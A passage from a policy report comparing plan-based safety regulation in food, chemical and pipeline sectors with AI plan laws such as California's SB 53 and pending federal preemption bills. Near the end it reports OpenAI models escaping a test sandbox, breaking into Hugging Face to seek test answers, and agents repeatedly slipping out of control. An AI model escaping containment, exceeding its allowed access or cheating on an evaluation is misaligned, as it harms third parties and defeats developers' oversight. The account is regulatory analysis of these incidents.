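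FSIS declared E. coli O157:H7 an adulterant in ground beef in 1994, two years before it required HACCP plans, so plants can't legally sell ground beef that contains it. After 2001, the same plants had no enforceable limit on Salmonella. The difference comes from how courts and officials read a statute, not from anything learned through HACCP plans.

An AI regulator could run into a similar problem. If a law lets an office check a company's procedures, and the office sets a limit on what a finished model can do, the company could object that the dangerous ability came from a model it licensed from someone else.

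*Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, reports that the ruling ended the department's authority to shut plants for exceeding the standard. FSIS kept testing, but it had already given up many of its detailed rules on the understanding that the limits would keep plants accountable. After the ruling, plants kept their new flexibility without the enforcement meant to accompany it.

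#### The second attempt

In August 2024, FSIS tried again, this time with poultry. It proposed to declare raw chicken and some turkey products adulterated if they contained certain levels and types of Salmonella, without having to show that anything had gone wrong in the plant. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* reports that the level was 10 colony-forming units (a count of living bacteria) per gram.

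The proposal would also have strengthened the plans. Plants would have had to sample birds early in processing and again after chilling, which would have shown how much contamination the plant itself added or removed. This information was missing in the Supreme Beef case. Plants would also have had to send their results to FSIS electronically.

The agency withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. According to its Federal Register notice (2025), it had received 7,089 comments, most of them from organised letter-writing campaigns, and 1,415 were unique. The most disputed points included its legal authority to set the limits, the levels it had chosen and the cost to small growers and processors. FSIS said it still wanted to reduce Salmonella illness but needed to reassess its approach. The comment period had ended three days before a new administration took office, so a different administration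 reviewed the comments.

Almost 29 years after the plan rule, this attempt at a general Salmonella limit for raw poultry had also failed. Little evidence suggests that the plans caused these failures. Supreme Beef won on the wording of the statute, and the main objections to the 2024 proposal were about law, science and cost. Congress could have changed the definition after 2001 but did not.

### Chemical plant security

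After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant or steal its chemicals. Bills to address this failed for five years. As the 2006 elections approached, members of Congress feared criticism for having done nothing and settled on a page and a half of text in a spending bill, according to a Federal Bar Association article (2008). The law passed in October 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security used it to create a programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS).

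The programme was stricter than any American AI plan law. A high-risk plant had to assess its weaknesses, submit a security plan and carry it out, and the department approved or rejected each submission (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The plan had to meet 18 performance standards covering areas such as the perimeter, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors then visited to check whether the plant was following its plan.

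But Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". Congress kept that wording when it re-enacted the programme in 2014, and it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 622* (2017). The same section requires the department to reject a plan that fails the performance standards. So if a plant left its chlorine tanks easy to reach, the department could reject its plan, but it couldn't insist on a fence, guards or cameras. Even if inspectors had found after a thousand visits that one kind of alarm worked far better than the rest, the department couldn't have made it compulsory.

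The 2014 law came close to creating fixed measures for plants in the two lower risk tiers. It required the department to publish a list of specific security measures that would be sufficient. A plant that adopted them could certify its own plan and skip the usual approval, while a plant that departed significantly from the list had to explain why its alternative met the standards. The government thus turned its experience into specific requirements, but only for plants that chose to follow them.

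Checking staff for links to terrorism was closer to a binding requirement. Companies can't do this themselves because the government holds the watchlist, so in 2015 the department began doing it for them and gave plants four ways to comply. By July 2023 it was continuously checking about 500,000 people, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Here the state knew more than the companies, whereas the usual argument for plans assumes the opposite.

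#### How the programme ended

Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), and the programme's legal authority expired before the Senate acted. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported Paul's prediction that "nobody will notice".

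In September 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, urged the Senate to pass the extension and described strong support from industry. Regulated companies had already paid for their security and may have wanted competitors to do the same. They also relied on the watchlist checks, and the programme could not force any particular expense on them.

Nobody had revived the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) chemical security programme by September 2026, when GAO described it as discontinued. CISA says in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it can no longer require plants to carry out their plans. The owners of about 3,200 high-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security they need.

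When the CFATS programme ended, the government lost much of what it had learned. CISA officials told GAO that they had used inspection data to spot trends in risk, but when GAO asked to see the old data, the agency no longer kept it in a form GAO could readily review. Active staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and company representatives said they had lost experienced contacts. Supporters of AI plan laws expect regulators to build up knowledge over years, as regulators did under CFATS for 16 years until one senator's objection stopped the work.

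CFATS is the best evidence in these four histories that a law requiring plans can hold back a stricter one. In November 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let the government require some high-risk plants to adopt safer processes, but it never became law. Congress repeatedly extended the existing programme instead. The evidence is only suggestive, because Congress had also failed to pass a strict law between 2001 and 2006, when there was no programme to extend.

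### Chemical accident prevention

In 1990, Congress called for two federal rules on accidents at plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Labor Department's process-safety rule, issued in 1992, protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) risk-management rule, issued in 1996, protects people who live nearby. Both rules require companies to analyse what could go wrong, adopt procedures to prevent it and prepare for emergencies. The EPA also requires them to file a summary of their plans, including past accidents.

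The Labor Department's rule has barely changed in more than 30 years. EPA has changed its rule repeatedly, starting after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in April 2013. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August.

- **January 2017.** EPA added requirements for accident prevention, emergency response and public disclosure, a week before a new president took office. On its page about the rule, EPA says that key provisions were put on hold and most never took effect.
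- **December 2019.** EPA rescinded or weakened several of the 2017 requirements.
- **March 2024.** Under another administration, EPA published a new rule that restored many of them. It told some plants in accident-prone industries to study safer technologies and, in certain cases, to install safeguards.
- **February 2026.** EPA proposed to remove or loosen much of the 2024 rule.

According to Mills and Brogdon's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (2026), the 2026 proposal would cut back outside audits, studies of safer technology, public information and employees' part in safety decisions. EPA expects it to save companies roughly $240 million a year. In an August alert, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane wrote that a final rule was likely later in the year. There was no sign of one by early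 December.

Even the 2024 rule was only partly a binding standard. It mostly required companies to do more analysis and allow more outside checks, much as Illinois's audits do for AI. Its requirement to install safeguards went further, but it covered a minority of plants and let them choose which measures to use.

EPA justified its retreat partly by a lack of evidence. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to remove burdens where "there is not specific data available to show" that the current requirements reduce accidents. Such data would be hard to find because most of the 2017 requirements never took effect, and the 2024 rule gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of its new duties. Any rule about rare disasters could face this argument, and a limit on dangerous AI models would be even more vulnerable to it, since nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents.

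#### California's refineries

California also tightened its process-safety rules for refineries, and its version survived. The new rule took effect on 1 October 2017, after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012 led about 15,000 people to seek medical treatment. A refinery must consider safeguards in a set order, starting with those that remove a hazard altogether, and adopt the most protective measures that are feasible. It must give written reasons for rejecting a safeguard that its own safety team recommends.

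The state still doesn't specify which safeguards to use, so this too is a planning rule. But a refinery can no longer choose a weak safeguard merely because it judged that safeguard adequate in its own analysis. Under a similar rule for AI, a company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon would have to explain why it added a filter when it could have kept dangerous material out of the training data.

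California had several advantages over EPA. It regulated little more than a dozen refineries, while EPA's rule covers about 12,000 sites of many kinds. The fire had happened in a densely populated part of the state. The same party held the governor's office throughout, while control of the White House changed in 2017, 2021 and 2025. California's experience shows that officials can write a stricter planning rule for the same hazard and keep it, but one case isn't enough to tell which of these advantages made the difference.

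### Pipeline cybersecurity

US regulation of pipeline cybersecurity went from specific rules to plans. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computer systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers in the Southeast queued for petrol. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines.

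TSA issued two emergency orders without the usual public consultation. The first, in May, required about 100 operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. The second, in July, required specific technical measures by set dates. TSA treated the second order's details as sensitive and did not publish them in full at first.

Pipeline companies objected that parts of the July order suited office computers but could disrupt the equipment that controls valves and pumps. For example, restarting a pipeline's control system to install a security update may interrupt the flow of fuel. Companies also said they couldn't meet some of the deadlines.

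In July 2022 TSA replaced the second order with one that sets four broad aims: separating industrial systems from office networks, controlling access, detecting attacks and fixing known weaknesses. Each operator writes a plan showing how it will achieve them, and TSA must approve the plan before holding the operator to it. Operators must also test regularly whether their measures work. TSA had already relaxed the reporting deadline to 24 hours. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that kept the flexible approach.

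TSA's change loosened the rules without returning operators to self-regulation. They still had more duties than before the attack, and more than SB 53 gives AI developers, whose plans need no official's approval.

TSA's experience gives some support to the case for learning from plans before writing binding rules. The agency wrote a specific rule within about ten weeks of an emergency, with no plans or mandatory incident reports to draw on, and had to rewrite it a year later. The offshore drilling regulator was better prepared for Deepwater Horizon because it had been working on its management-system rule for four years. An AI regulator that had studied companies' plans might write a better emergency rule after a serious incident. But someone would need the legal power to issue one, and the regulator would need to have read the plans closely enough to know which safeguards companies could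 use immediately.

### Four factors compared

Like the six histories in the previous section, these four are not a representative sample, so the share that led to binding standards doesn't show how often plan laws do so in general. The selection probably also misses failures where nobody ever tried to strengthen a plan rule, because these leave no court case or withdrawn proposal to find. The Labor Department's process-safety rule is close to such a case. Nearly all of the cases are American.

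The comparison can test simple explanations. A factor present in both groups can't be enough by itself to produce lasting binding rules. The table covers four candidate factors, with rough numbers of regulated companies or sites.

| Regime | Binding rules | Disaster | Legal power to set them | Regulator's data | Firms or sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC data security | 2021 | No single one | Yes | Little; companies didn't file their programmes | Thousands |
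| New York financial cybersecurity | 2017 in part; 2023 | No single one | Yes | Incident reports and investigations | Thousands |
| Health data | Proposed 2025 | No single one | Yes | Breach reports under another law | Hundreds of thousands |
| Offshore drilling | 2010 and 2016; partly loosened 2019, tightened 2023 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes | Inspections and accident investigations | About a hundred |
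| Gas pipelines | 2019 | San Bruno, 2010 | Yes, and Congress ordered its use | Inspections and accident investigations | About a thousand |
| Bank capital | Agreed 2017; adoption uneven | Financial crisis, 2008 | Through each country's law | Banks' models compared on the same borrowers | Mostly large banks |
| Meat: Salmonella limits | 1996; barred 2001 | E. coli outbreak, 1993 | No, a court ruled | Government's own tests | About 9,000 |
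| Chemical plant security | None on particular measures | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Statute forbade it | Every plan, plus inspections | About 3,200 |
| Chemical accidents, federal | Some in 2024; may be rescinded | West, Texas, 2013 | Yes | Plan summaries and accident histories | About 12,000 |
| California refineries | Stricter planning duty, 2017 | Richmond fire, 2012 | Yes | Plans and inspections | About a dozen |
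| Pipeline cybersecurity | 2021; replaced 2022 | Colonial attack, 2021 | Yes, in emergencies | Incident reports from 2021 | About a hundred |

Quality Assurance Magazine's *FSIS Completes Review of PR/HACCP Systems Final Rule* reports about 6,500 meat plants under federal inspection and 2,550 under state inspection.

The cases that ended with binding rules differ from the others most clearly in the regulator's legal power. No binding rule survived where a court or a statute denied the regulator the power to set a limit or require a particular measure, even if the regulator was well informed. FSIS tested the meat itself and Homeland Security read every high-risk plant's plan, so both had better information than the FTC, which tightened its rule without ever collecting companies' programmes. Part of this result is nearly true by definition, since an agency can't make rules it has no power to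 make. But Congress could have supplied the missing power and didn't in either case, despite having more than 20 years after Supreme Beef and 16 years of CFATS.

The power to issue binding rules doesn't guarantee that they will last, because an agency that can write a rule can usually repeal it. EPA used the same authority to tighten its rule, loosen it, tighten it again and propose loosening it once more. The administration changed before federal agencies could finish their proposals on poultry and health data. New York's financial regulator and California's refinery regulator avoided this problem, which is mildly encouraging for state AI laws. Congress can also make a federal rule harder to abandon by requiring it by statute, as it did for gas pipelines.

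Disasters have preceded both successful and failed attempts at binding rules. The 1993 outbreak, the West explosion and the Colonial attack all led to stricter rules, but courts or later officials undid much of them. New York's financial regulator and the FTC tightened their rules without being prompted by any single disaster. A disaster seems to help start a rule quickly but is much less reliable at keeping it in place, particularly if officials write the rule in a hurry or base it on doubtful legal authority.

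Better data helped regulators most when it pointed to a specific fix. New York's incident reports identified weak login systems, and a rule requiring stronger ones followed. FSIS had measured the Salmonella in Supreme Beef's meat, but its test couldn't show whether the plant had caused the contamination, and the court relied on that gap. For AI, this suggests that evidence of which missing safeguard allowed an incident will be more useful to a regulator than a count of incidents.

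Having fewer companies to regulate does not necessarily lead to fixed requirements. New York and the FTC wrote them for thousands of companies, while TSA moved away from them with only about 100. When there are few companies, a regulator can practically approve each one's plan, and so demand safety without writing one rule for everyone. California could copy TSA and review each AI developer's plan before it takes effect. A developer could then no longer set its own limit unchallenged, even if the state never wrote one.

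## Whether a plan law weakens the push for binding rules

Regulators can write binding rules only if legislators give them the power, and legislators are more likely to do so when voters, campaigners and officials press for it. A plan law could reduce that pressure by persuading people that someone is already dealing with the problem. Congress could also block binding state rules by copying a state plan law and barring the states from going further.

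Most of the research on reassurance concerns a related case, in which companies restrain themselves before any law makes them.

### Experiments on voluntary action

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on six environmental issues with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants first gave their opinion of a strict government rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drinks. They then read about companies that had voluntarily agreed to do something milder, and gave their opinion of the rule again.

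The researchers varied how many companies took part (all or half) and how much the companies did. In the plastics scenario, companies promised containers with at least 70 percent recycled content or only 30 percent. The table shows the change in support for the strict rule, on a scale from 0 to 100, using figures from their *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Each participant considered three issues, and the ranges span the three results.

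| Group | Participants | All companies promise a lot | All companies promise a little | Half of companies promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| People who had signed a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Federal, state and local officials | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

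Even a weak promise reduced activists' support for regulation considerably, as long as every company made it. When only half the companies took part, even a strong promise had almost no effect. Officials' support shifted in the same way, but by less. Among 1,708 members of the public, participation by every company again mattered most, and the strength of the promise made little difference.

A further experiment with 608 officials varied the share of companies taking part. In answers to the first scenario officials read on each issue, support for regulation fell by 4 points when half the companies took part, 8 points when 95 percent did, and 14 points when all did. The step from 95 percent to full participation accounted for 6 of the 14 points.

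In simulations by Malhotra and colleagues (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4 percent when it made a strong one. They conclude that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

The simulations depend on answers that people gave moments after reading an invented scenario, with no opponents arguing back and no accident in the news. About 9 percent of the invited officials completed the first survey and 6 percent the second, and at least three-quarters of the respondents worked in local government.

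A later study, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), suggests the effect on the general public is much smaller. Its two experiments used real companies' campaigns and included more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle-deposit law. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulating those insecticides by about 3 points out of 100.

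Kim and colleagues think the Walmart result combines two opposing effects. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to believe the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with lower support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier scenario in which a whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check built into the survey, support fell by less than two points. These results are hard to reconcile with the large drops Malhotra and colleagues reported, so it isn't safe to assume that a plan law will make voters complacent. But Kim and colleagues didn't retest activists or officials, who have much more influence than voters over whether a strict bill gets written. If reassurance delays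 binding rules, it probably does so mainly through activists and officials.

### Making a campaign not worth its cost

People can also stop pressing for a law without any change in their opinion of it, because winning the law would cost more than it is worth. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of this, using pollution as the example. It has three stages:

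1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the result determines how much more the companies must cut.
3. Companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules now apply.

Companies can prevent a strict law without matching its requirements if they do enough that the remaining improvement isn't worth the effort of campaigning for the law.

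In a simplified example with invented numbers, a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a successful campaign for it would cost $30 million. If companies do nothing, campaigning is worthwhile. If they voluntarily adopt measures worth $75 million, the law would add only $25 million, so the public is better off not campaigning, and the companies avoid the law by providing three-quarters of its benefit.

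The cost of campaigning determines what companies do:

- If a campaign would cost more than $100 million, nobody will start one, and companies needn't do anything.
- If it would cost $30 million, companies can prevent it with measures worth a little over $70 million.
- If it would cost only $5 million, companies would have to offer more than $95 million. They may prefer to do nothing voluntarily and fight the law.

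In the full model, voluntary cuts also change how hard each side fights. Companies resist further cuts more strongly, because each additional cut costs more than the last. Consumers press less hard, because each additional cut is worth less to them. Maxwell and colleagues still conclude that, under certain conditions, the public does better when companies prevent the campaign with voluntary cuts than when consumers campaign. If consumers lobbied after the voluntary cuts, the law would require less than it would have without them, but the difference would be smaller than the voluntary cuts, so total cuts would be larger. Consumers who still choose not to lobby must therefore be better off than if companies had made no voluntary cuts.

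Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although the government didn't regulate them. States where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. This supports the claim that companies cut pollution when they fear regulation. It is much weaker evidence that the cuts prevented regulation, because the test measured pollution, not whether laws passed.

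*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents another economic model, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. American offshore drilling had nearly two decades of voluntary safety systems before regulators required them. This fits the model's prediction but doesn't show that the voluntary systems caused the delay.

### From voluntary promises to a legal duty

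A mandatory plan law resembles the scenarios in which a whole industry takes part, because every company it covers must have a plan. The companies decide how much to promise. If they promise little, the closest scenario is the one in which a whole industry makes a weak promise, which lowered officials' support for strict regulation by 7 to 10 points.

But the scenarios described companies acting "without being required by the government", which isn't true under a plan law. People who learn that a law exists might conclude that the government has dealt with the problem, so a law could reassure them more than voluntary action does. They might also conclude that the government is able to regulate AI, which would make a stricter law seem more realistic. Kim and colleagues suggest that voluntary action can affect support in both ways, and none of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger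 under a plan law.

Most of the strict rules in the experiments were outright bans, for example on selling bluefin tuna. Someone who stops supporting a ban after hearing about voluntary measures might still support a limit on how much an AI model may help with a biological weapon.

The economic model fits AI plans badly in one important respect. Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies can't reverse their voluntary measures, for example because they have built them into their factories, but an AI developer can rewrite its plan under California's law. The public might therefore give up a campaign in return for a limit that the company later loosens.

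Under the model, plan laws could also help campaigners. In 1986 Congress required companies to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government began publishing the figures in 1989. Maxwell and colleagues argue that this made it cheaper for the public to learn about pollution and organise against it, which increased the threat of regulation. In the invented example, if published information cut the cost of a campaign from $30 million to $20 million, it would again be worth campaigning for the remaining $25 million benefit.

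A plan law may both reassure people and inform them, and which effect is stronger depends on what companies have to publish. A vague plan reassures people without giving campaigners anything to use. A plan with measurable limits, or a public report of a serious incident, makes it easier to argue for a binding rule. California keeps companies' assessments of internal models confidential, so its law is less useful to campaigners as well as to researchers.

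### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress can preempt state law, meaning that federal law displaces it, and this can block binding state rules much more reliably than reassurance can. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not.

Suppose Congress required every large developer to publish a safety plan with limits that the developer chooses, and California then wanted to ban any model that raises novices' success at planning dangerous laboratory work by more than 10 percentage points. If the federal law allowed stricter state rules, California could pass its ban. If the federal law prohibited them, a court would strike the ban down, and anyone who wanted a binding limit would have to persuade Congress.

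SB 53 already bars California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. This avoids duplicate paperwork without lowering the standard, though it covers only incident reports.

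In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a dependable limit on state rules would need an act of Congress. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers three efforts that deal directly with frontier developers.

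| Proposal | Stage | What it would require | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Published plans, with thresholds the developer uses; penalties up to $1 million a day | Bars state laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size | Sets "uniform national standards" |
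| Senate talks | No published text in mid-September 2026 | A duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks; a government power to block some unsafe models | Would override state AI laws |

#### The House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft for comment. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft closely follows the state laws, with the same revenue cutoff for large developers and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers would still choose their own thresholds and explain them.

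The daily penalty makes the draft tougher than California's law, since a 30-day violation could cost a company up to $30 million. The draft would also write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A permanent federal body that evaluates models could gather the knowledge needed for a binding standard.

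The bar on state laws is the main worry. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the bill doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and DLA Piper also thinks the three laws could be displaced. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the bill would turn the floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

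Two features limit the damage the draft could do to binding state rules. First, it would leave alone state laws on the use or deployment of models, so a state might try to defend a ban on releasing a dangerous model as a rule about deployment. A developer would answer that the ban in effect regulates how it builds models, and courts would have to decide. Second, the bar would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did not act, states would regain their power, unlike in chemical security, where Congress's failure to act ended the federal rules. But three years is a long time in an industry whose technology changes within months. The bar could block the state-set baseline standards that California officials proposed in November 2026 if it took effect before the state adopted them.

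Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. They say they want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). National standards stay uniform only if states can't add to them, so that aim points towards a federal ceiling on state rules. The bill would extend Illinois's approach of independent audits nationwide but, as in Illinois, the audits wouldn't set a common risk limit.

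#### The Senate talks

A ceiling is much easier to defend if the federal rule is strong. Senate negotiators are discussing a trade of that kind, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which describes reporting by Reuters. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

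The senators in the talks are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They hadn't settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The details came from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, so the eventual bill could look quite different.

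The trade is risky for supporters of binding standards because companies have reason to resist a power to block their models but to welcome relief from several state laws. If negotiators weaken the blocking power to win votes and keep the override of state laws, the result would be a law that requires plans and stops states from requiring more, which is the outcome critics of plan laws fear most. If they keep both, states would lose their freedom to go further, but the country would have a binding rule sooner than most of the industries in the earlier comparison did.

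Companies don't all want the same thing from Congress. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the Great American AI Act, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The ceiling alone wasn't enough to win industry's support. OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill that would have limited liability for catastrophic harm suggests at least one large developer also wants legal protection in return for publishing its plans.

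### Demand for control while plan laws were in force

By September 2026 California's plan law had been in force for more than eight months, and New York and Illinois had passed their own. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had nonetheless become more willing to regulate AI development, though progress might not be quick. Senators were discussing a power to block models, which goes far beyond the state laws.

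This counts against the strongest version of the substitution argument, that a plan law ends demand for anything stricter. It is weak evidence about milder versions, because nobody can observe how much demand there would have been without the plan laws. Alarming events could have raised demand by more than the laws lowered it. When Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the FRONTIER Act, it cited an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Many voters may also never have heard of SB 53, in which case it could not have reassured them.

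The state laws may even have increased the demand for federal action. Once several states regulate the same companies, those companies and their allies in Congress have a reason to want one national law, and supporters of stricter rules can ask for something in return. The survey experiments couldn't detect such an effect because they asked people for their opinions and involved no bargaining.

A better test of reassurance would adapt Malhotra and colleagues' experiment to AI. Researchers could tell a random half of a group of legislators and their staff what a plan law requires, then ask everyone whether they support a binding limit on dangerous abilities. Telling some of the informed half that companies write their own limits would also show whether officials respond to a plan's contents or only to its existence.

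## What AI companies' plans have taught regulators and whether practice has converged

In the first eleven months of SB 53, officials learned a good deal about how frontier models misbehave during development, mostly from companies' voluntary announcements, reporters, subpoenas, and a company that OpenAI's models had hacked. The reporting channels SB 53 created have contributed little that anyone outside California's government can see.

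Supporters of plan laws expect regulators to learn more than this and companies' practices to converge further. There is now some evidence on both.

### What reaches the state

| What the company supplies | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety plan | Published, then republished within 30 days of a material change | Everyone, apart from redacted parts |
| California: report on a new model | Before release | Everyone |
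| California: summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
| California: critical incident report | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU code: full plan and a report on each model | Plan within five business days of approval, model report by the time of sale with some delay allowed | The European Commission's AI Office |

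Companies may redact their published California plans to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. These exceptions are reasonable, but they can also cover details an outside expert would need to judge a company's defences. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025).

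An incident report may not teach the state much either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement. New York's financial regulator wrote its login rule because it knew which safeguard had failed at company after company, but a short statement might not identify the failed safeguard.

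The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports that developers file but need not review those from the public, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The filing portal is on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which gives no figures for staff or filings. That placement suggests that the office is better prepared to assess reports about hacking than about pathogens. The office has hired at least one contributor to the Carnegie report on SB 53, in which Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed plans should be and how to sort incident information.

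The EU's AI Office is in a better position, since it receives unredacted plans and can compare companies' model reports. But it has had enforcement powers over these companies only since August 2026, and outsiders can't see what it has learned.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were running in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI, they had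 reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident. Companies must report most incidents only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and this one didn't. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but it exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, but a company deciding whether to report would probably not raise that argument against itself.

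A reporting duty also can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of fifteen states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several tests at once. If a company isn't watching its models closely, it may never discover an incident, so a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery may never start.

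Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, as the office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has since admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is the most informative number about these failures, and it came from an investigation that began with a public scandal. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

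SB 53 doesn't seem to have given California much of a head start over the fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI, though the comparison is rough. None of those states had a plan law like California's, yet by early August they knew about as much as California did, because all of them were relying on the press and on what the companies had chosen to publish. The fifteen states cited consumer-protection and privacy laws and asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

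The state's November proposals for baseline standards cite dozens of recent incidents. Since SB 53 did not require companies to report the best-known incident, most of the evidence behind the proposals probably came from sources other than the law's required reports. The law may have helped in less visible ways. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, it protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list does not include journalists, although people familiar with OpenAI's training practices gave Reuters some of the details that the fifteen states cited.

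### Holding a company to its own plan

The first public test of whether SB 53 could enforce a plan came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

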